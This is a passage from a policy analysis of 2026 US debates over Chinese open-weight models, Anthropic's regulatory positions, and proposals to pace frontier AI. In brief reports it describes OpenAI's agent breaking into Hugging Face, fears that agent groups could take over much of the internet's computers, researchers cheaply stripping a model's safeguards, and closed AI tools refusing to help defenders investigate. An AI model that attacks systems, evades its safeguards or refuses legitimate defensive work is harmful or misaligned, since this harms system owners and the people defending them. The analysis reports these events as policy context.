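The committees' detailed examples are mostly of larger companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. DoorDash said it had used 25 Chinese model families in ways that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. But the chairmen wrote that companies "from Silicon Valley startups to Fortune 500 companies" were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with American ones.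 The chairmen and Sacks agree on the reasons companies use them.

### The security case

The chairmen nevertheless call the trend a security risk. The foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion program to remove and replace such equipment. The chairmen think the models could be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them, and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

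The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if its Chinese developer stops cooperating. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, although replacing one model inside a larger system might take up to six months. Cursor would probably find switching harder, because it would have to repeat its expensive training on a new base model. Startups may also face new restrictions on later versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

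The committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That is a good reason for startups to test their code carefully and for the government to be cautious about military software. Cotton's office noted that large defence contractors use Cursor.

The committees also warn about cyberattacks. For an estimated $4,400, researchers removed most of the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model, and its refusal rate fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This is a serious danger, but keeping American startups from using the model wouldn't reduce it, since an attacker could still download the weights. Testing models before release, which Amodei argues for, fits this danger better than restricting users does.

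Open models can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, closed AI tools refused to help investigate because they couldn't distinguish an attacker from a defender, according to Nvidia. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. Amodei accepts that open weights have benefits but doubts that defenders will always gain more than attackers. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

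### Who would lose, and who might gain

The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. It also recommends a standard for recording where models come from. A startup that sells only to restaurants could probably keep using Qwen. One that also sells to defence contractors might have to maintain two versions of its product or give up one group of customers.

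In November, the Trump administration was considering a lighter measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Posting a notice would cost almost nothing, but the measure is meant to discourage use, and a young company trying to win a cautious customer's trust could lose the sale. The measure is close to the labelling Sacks warned about in July, and it came from the administration he had served.

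Broad restrictions would most hurt startups that use models heavily, have thin profit margins or have fine-tuned a Chinese model so thoroughly that they can't easily replace it. Companies that host Chinese models or help others customize them would also lose business. Startups that already pay for Claude would lose less, though they would have a weaker alternative to point to when negotiating a price.

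American developers of open-weight models might gain. Thinking Machines could attract customers who could no longer use Kimi, although possible taint from Kimi's outputs makes this uncertain. More users would help, since Forkast reports roughly 4,000 downloads by 31 July, a fraction of what Kimi K3 attracted in its first week. However, Thinking Machines earns its money mainly from Tinker, its customization service.

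Garbarino and Moolenaar also want to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and have government agencies use their products. That would help challenger developers, while application startups could keep using Chinese models and switch once an American model was good and cheap enough. If the government restricted Chinese models before then, many of these startups would have to pay more or accept a worse model, and Anthropic would be among the companies competing for their business.

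## Do the rules Anthropic supports give it an advantage over smaller rivals?

The state laws Anthropic has supported probably give it no advantage over smaller rivals, because they exempt those rivals from the expensive requirements. The laws may give it a modest advantage over other large laboratories. Its draft federal bill deserves more suspicion. Nobody can yet say who would gain from its 2026 proposals to slow frontier development, since Anthropic has not written them as legislation.

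### How companies profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain millions have more reason to organise than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. Stigler thought industries mainly wanted subsidies, fixed prices, help against substitute products, and control over the entry of new rivals. He gave the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new company start a major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

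Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, they will sell less or charge more, and the company can raise its own price. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

A rule can help or hurt the company that asked for it, depending on whether its rivals are exempt. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $7 on each, for a profit of $300. A new rule adds 20 cents to its cost per unit and a dollar to its rivals'. If the rivals' higher costs let the company charge $10.50 without losing sales, its profit rises to $330. But if the rule exempts the rivals, the price stays at $10 and the company's profit falls to $280.

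In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how people with different motives can support the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were closed. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could quote the Baptists while also pleasing the bootleggers. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. Anthropic could fit both roles, since it believes in the dangers of AI and also sells it.

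### What would count as evidence?

We can learn little from a company's support for a rule it can easily afford, because a large company can afford most rules. In the Washington Examiner article, Eric Miller compares Anthropic to a maker of brand-name drugs that designs an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Designing such a process would be regulatory capture. But the same company might also support a rule requiring clean factories, and its ability to pay for them wouldn't mean it supported the rule to keep generics out.

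Five questions help to separate the two cases:

| Question | Evidence of capture | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Smaller rivals pay a larger share of their revenue | Smaller rivals pay little or nothing |
| Who can enter the market? | A new developer needs a licence or a costly test | A new developer can release a model without permission |
| Which version did the company prefer? | It resisted changes that would help smaller rivals | It proposed or accepted them |
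| Does the rule protect the company? | It shields the company from regulators or stricter laws | It exposes the company to more enforcement |
| What has the company given up? | Only things that cost it nothing | Revenue, or part of its lead |

### The evidence for Sacks

SB 53 looks like Salop and Scheffman's product standard in one respect, because it makes compulsory much of what Anthropic already did. The law therefore costs Anthropic very little, but it also costs smaller developers very little, and they can release a model without asking anyone for permission. Costs rise most for companies with more than $500 million in revenue that had published less about safety than Anthropic. Anthropic warned that companies might cut back their safety programs without the law. This concern was partly commercial, since a large rival that skips safety work can undercut one that pays for it.

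Other large laboratories also accepted SB 53. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was "pleased" with the law, and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. The most likely explanation is that legislators had made the law mild, though Stigler would have been suspicious of any law that the biggest companies welcome. A mild law that exempts small companies is a poor way to keep them out of the market.

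The draft federal bill is better evidence for Sacks, because it would make a dangerous model hard to block. Hashim calls it the work of a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

Anthropic had reason to want protection. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick wrote on the blog Techdirt that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. The models stayed off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

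A rule that protects Anthropic from regulators could amount to regulatory capture if it benefits the company and harms the public. But it would also protect smaller frontier developers, who may need it more. A company with one product and six months of cash would struggle to survive a twenty-day shutdown that Anthropic could withstand. Sacks accused Anthropic of using strict rules to harm startups, whereas the draft's procedure for blocking models is suspect because it is lenient.

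Sacks's charge fits the draft bill's compute threshold better. The threshold would cover challenger developers that the state laws don't, many of which Anthropic's June framework would have exempted. Anthropic's preferred rules therefore moved in the wrong direction between June and October. This may have been careless drafting, since the bill was unfinished, but the burden would fall on smaller developers either way.

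### The evidence for Anthropic

Anthropic's record on exemptions is otherwise good. In 2024 it asked California to protect companies that adapt other developers' models, and it accepted a higher revenue threshold in SB 53 than it had suggested. The heaviest duties in these laws fall first on Anthropic and its largest competitors. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to support rules that exempt them.

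Anthropic's disagreements with the government have also hurt it. Constantin writes in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (2026) that the company is isolated in nearly every dispute over AI policy, though it is still the world's most valuable startup. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic lists its dispute with the Pentagon as a risk in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. A company running a sophisticated campaign to win favorable federal rules would presumably try harder to stay on good terms with the White House. However, Anthropic's most damaging conflicts were about other matters, such as a jailbreak, so they are evidence that it will accept losses but weak evidence about why it supports SB 53.

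According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also warns in its S-1 that tighter regulation in the West could help competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. So Anthropic told investors that regulation might hurt it, but this deserves only a little weight, because lawyers put almost every imaginable risk into such a document.

Anthropic's most persuasive sacrifice came at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Neither decision restricts Anthropic's rivals.

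The delay could cost Anthropic a lot. In August Kahn reported that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If its next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. But Anthropic announced the delay about five weeks after the press began covering its S-1, when a reputation for caution may have helped it. The safety benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

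Amodei also changed his position on preemption in the November essay. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more enforcement, which is evidence against regulatory capture. But giving states more freedom would also make their laws vary more. Startups have complained about that variation more than anything else, and it could make business harder for some of Anthropic's customers.

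### Should the leading companies slow down together?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable group of agents could have made the attack catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's computers.

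He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

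Parekh reports that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had opposed the idea two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires.

Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. According to Constantin, Sacks told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In an interview summarised by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he called the frontier market a duopoly of the two companies. He said that safety was their basic duty and that they should not use it to bargain for exemptions. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the wider fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

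Some opponents of corporate concentration share Sacks's suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to organise talks about safety.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did in November. But in the post that Constantin quotes, he told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and agreements between competitors are subject to antitrust scrutiny. Within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies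 coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

The consumers built their complaint from public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company would not wait for one. The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but it does make their worry about antitrust more than a pretext.

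A slowdown by one company is also unlikely to achieve much if its rivals continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. That explains why Anthropic wants everyone to accept the same limit, but it also means that a strict limit would interfere with its own business plan.

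### Would a slowdown help smaller developers?

Amodei said in August that his preferred rules would hold back the very best models but not developers who were catching up. If a challenger were one year behind the leader and both were improving at the same speed, a law that halved the leader's speed would shrink the gap to six months after one year and close it after two. The challenger would gain, but once it drew level the same limit would apply to it, so it could never overtake.

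The leaders could also gain. If Anthropic and OpenAI each planned to spend an extra $10 billion to keep up with the other, a limit on both could save them the money without changing which one was ahead. A secret agreement to compete less on quality would appeal to them for the same reason. In either case, application startups would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the existing ones.

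Amodei's two descriptions of the plan are hard to reconcile. In August he said that such rules would put frontier companies at a disadvantage to smaller competitors. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant their advantage over one another. Otherwise the two statements conflict, because the frontier companies would lose some of their advantage if smaller competitors caught up.

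Amodei has the stronger argument if racing between companies is what makes AI dangerous and if a public authority sets a limit that applies only to the most advanced models. A law could bind each company separately without requiring them to agree with each other, which would avoid most of Sacks's objection about a cartel. In November Amodei moved toward this by proposing legislation with speed limits and independent testing. Sacks's argument is stronger if the companies receive an antitrust exemption and then choose the limits themselves, because they could set a pace that suited their finances or write safety standards that a newcomer would find hard to meet. He would also be right if the dangers are small, because customers would then wait longer for better models and get nothing in return.

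Nobody can yet check whether the limits would spare smaller developers. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. An exemption for developers who are catching up would need a measure of capability and a rule for updating it, and without those, Amodei's assurance to smaller developers is only a statement of intent.

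### Motives on both sides

Anthropic's commercial motives are hard to separate from its safety motives because Amodei thinks one supports the other. He writes in his November essay that the company is best able to pull competitors toward better safety practices when it leads the industry. Someone who believes this will see commercial success as part of the mission, and could sincerely favor a rule that also protects Anthropic's lead. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of that lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, thinks this is only sometimes true.

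Dave Karpf is more sceptical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. This criticism does not depend on Amodei's motives.

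Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo notes that he and Craft Ventures said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. In July 2025, while he was a White House adviser, Craft led or joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron mentioned his White House job in its announcement. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a letter whether he had worked more than the 130 days a year his position allowed.

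In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies could help. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the claims of a conflict of interest were false. Neither Warren's letter nor the newspaper's count proves that he changed a policy to make money.

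Sacks, though, looks no better by the standard he applies to Anthropic, because he argued for removing state laws while he held stakes in companies that might have had to obey them. But his investments would explain only part of his position. A company like Vultron could gain from the repeal of a broad law such as Colorado's original act, but SB 53 does not apply to it unless it trains a frontier model. Sacks was also already warning about regulatory capture in 2023, before he joined the government.

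Sacks's preferred policy should be judged by its effects, just as Anthropic's should. Relying on product liability would spare a startup the cost of audits and approvals, and might let it release models sooner. But a single large judgment could put a young company out of business, while Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. Insurers might also charge a new developer with no safety record more than an established one. Sacks could sincerely want to protect startups from Anthropic and still favor a system in which Anthropic could survive a mistake more easily than they could.
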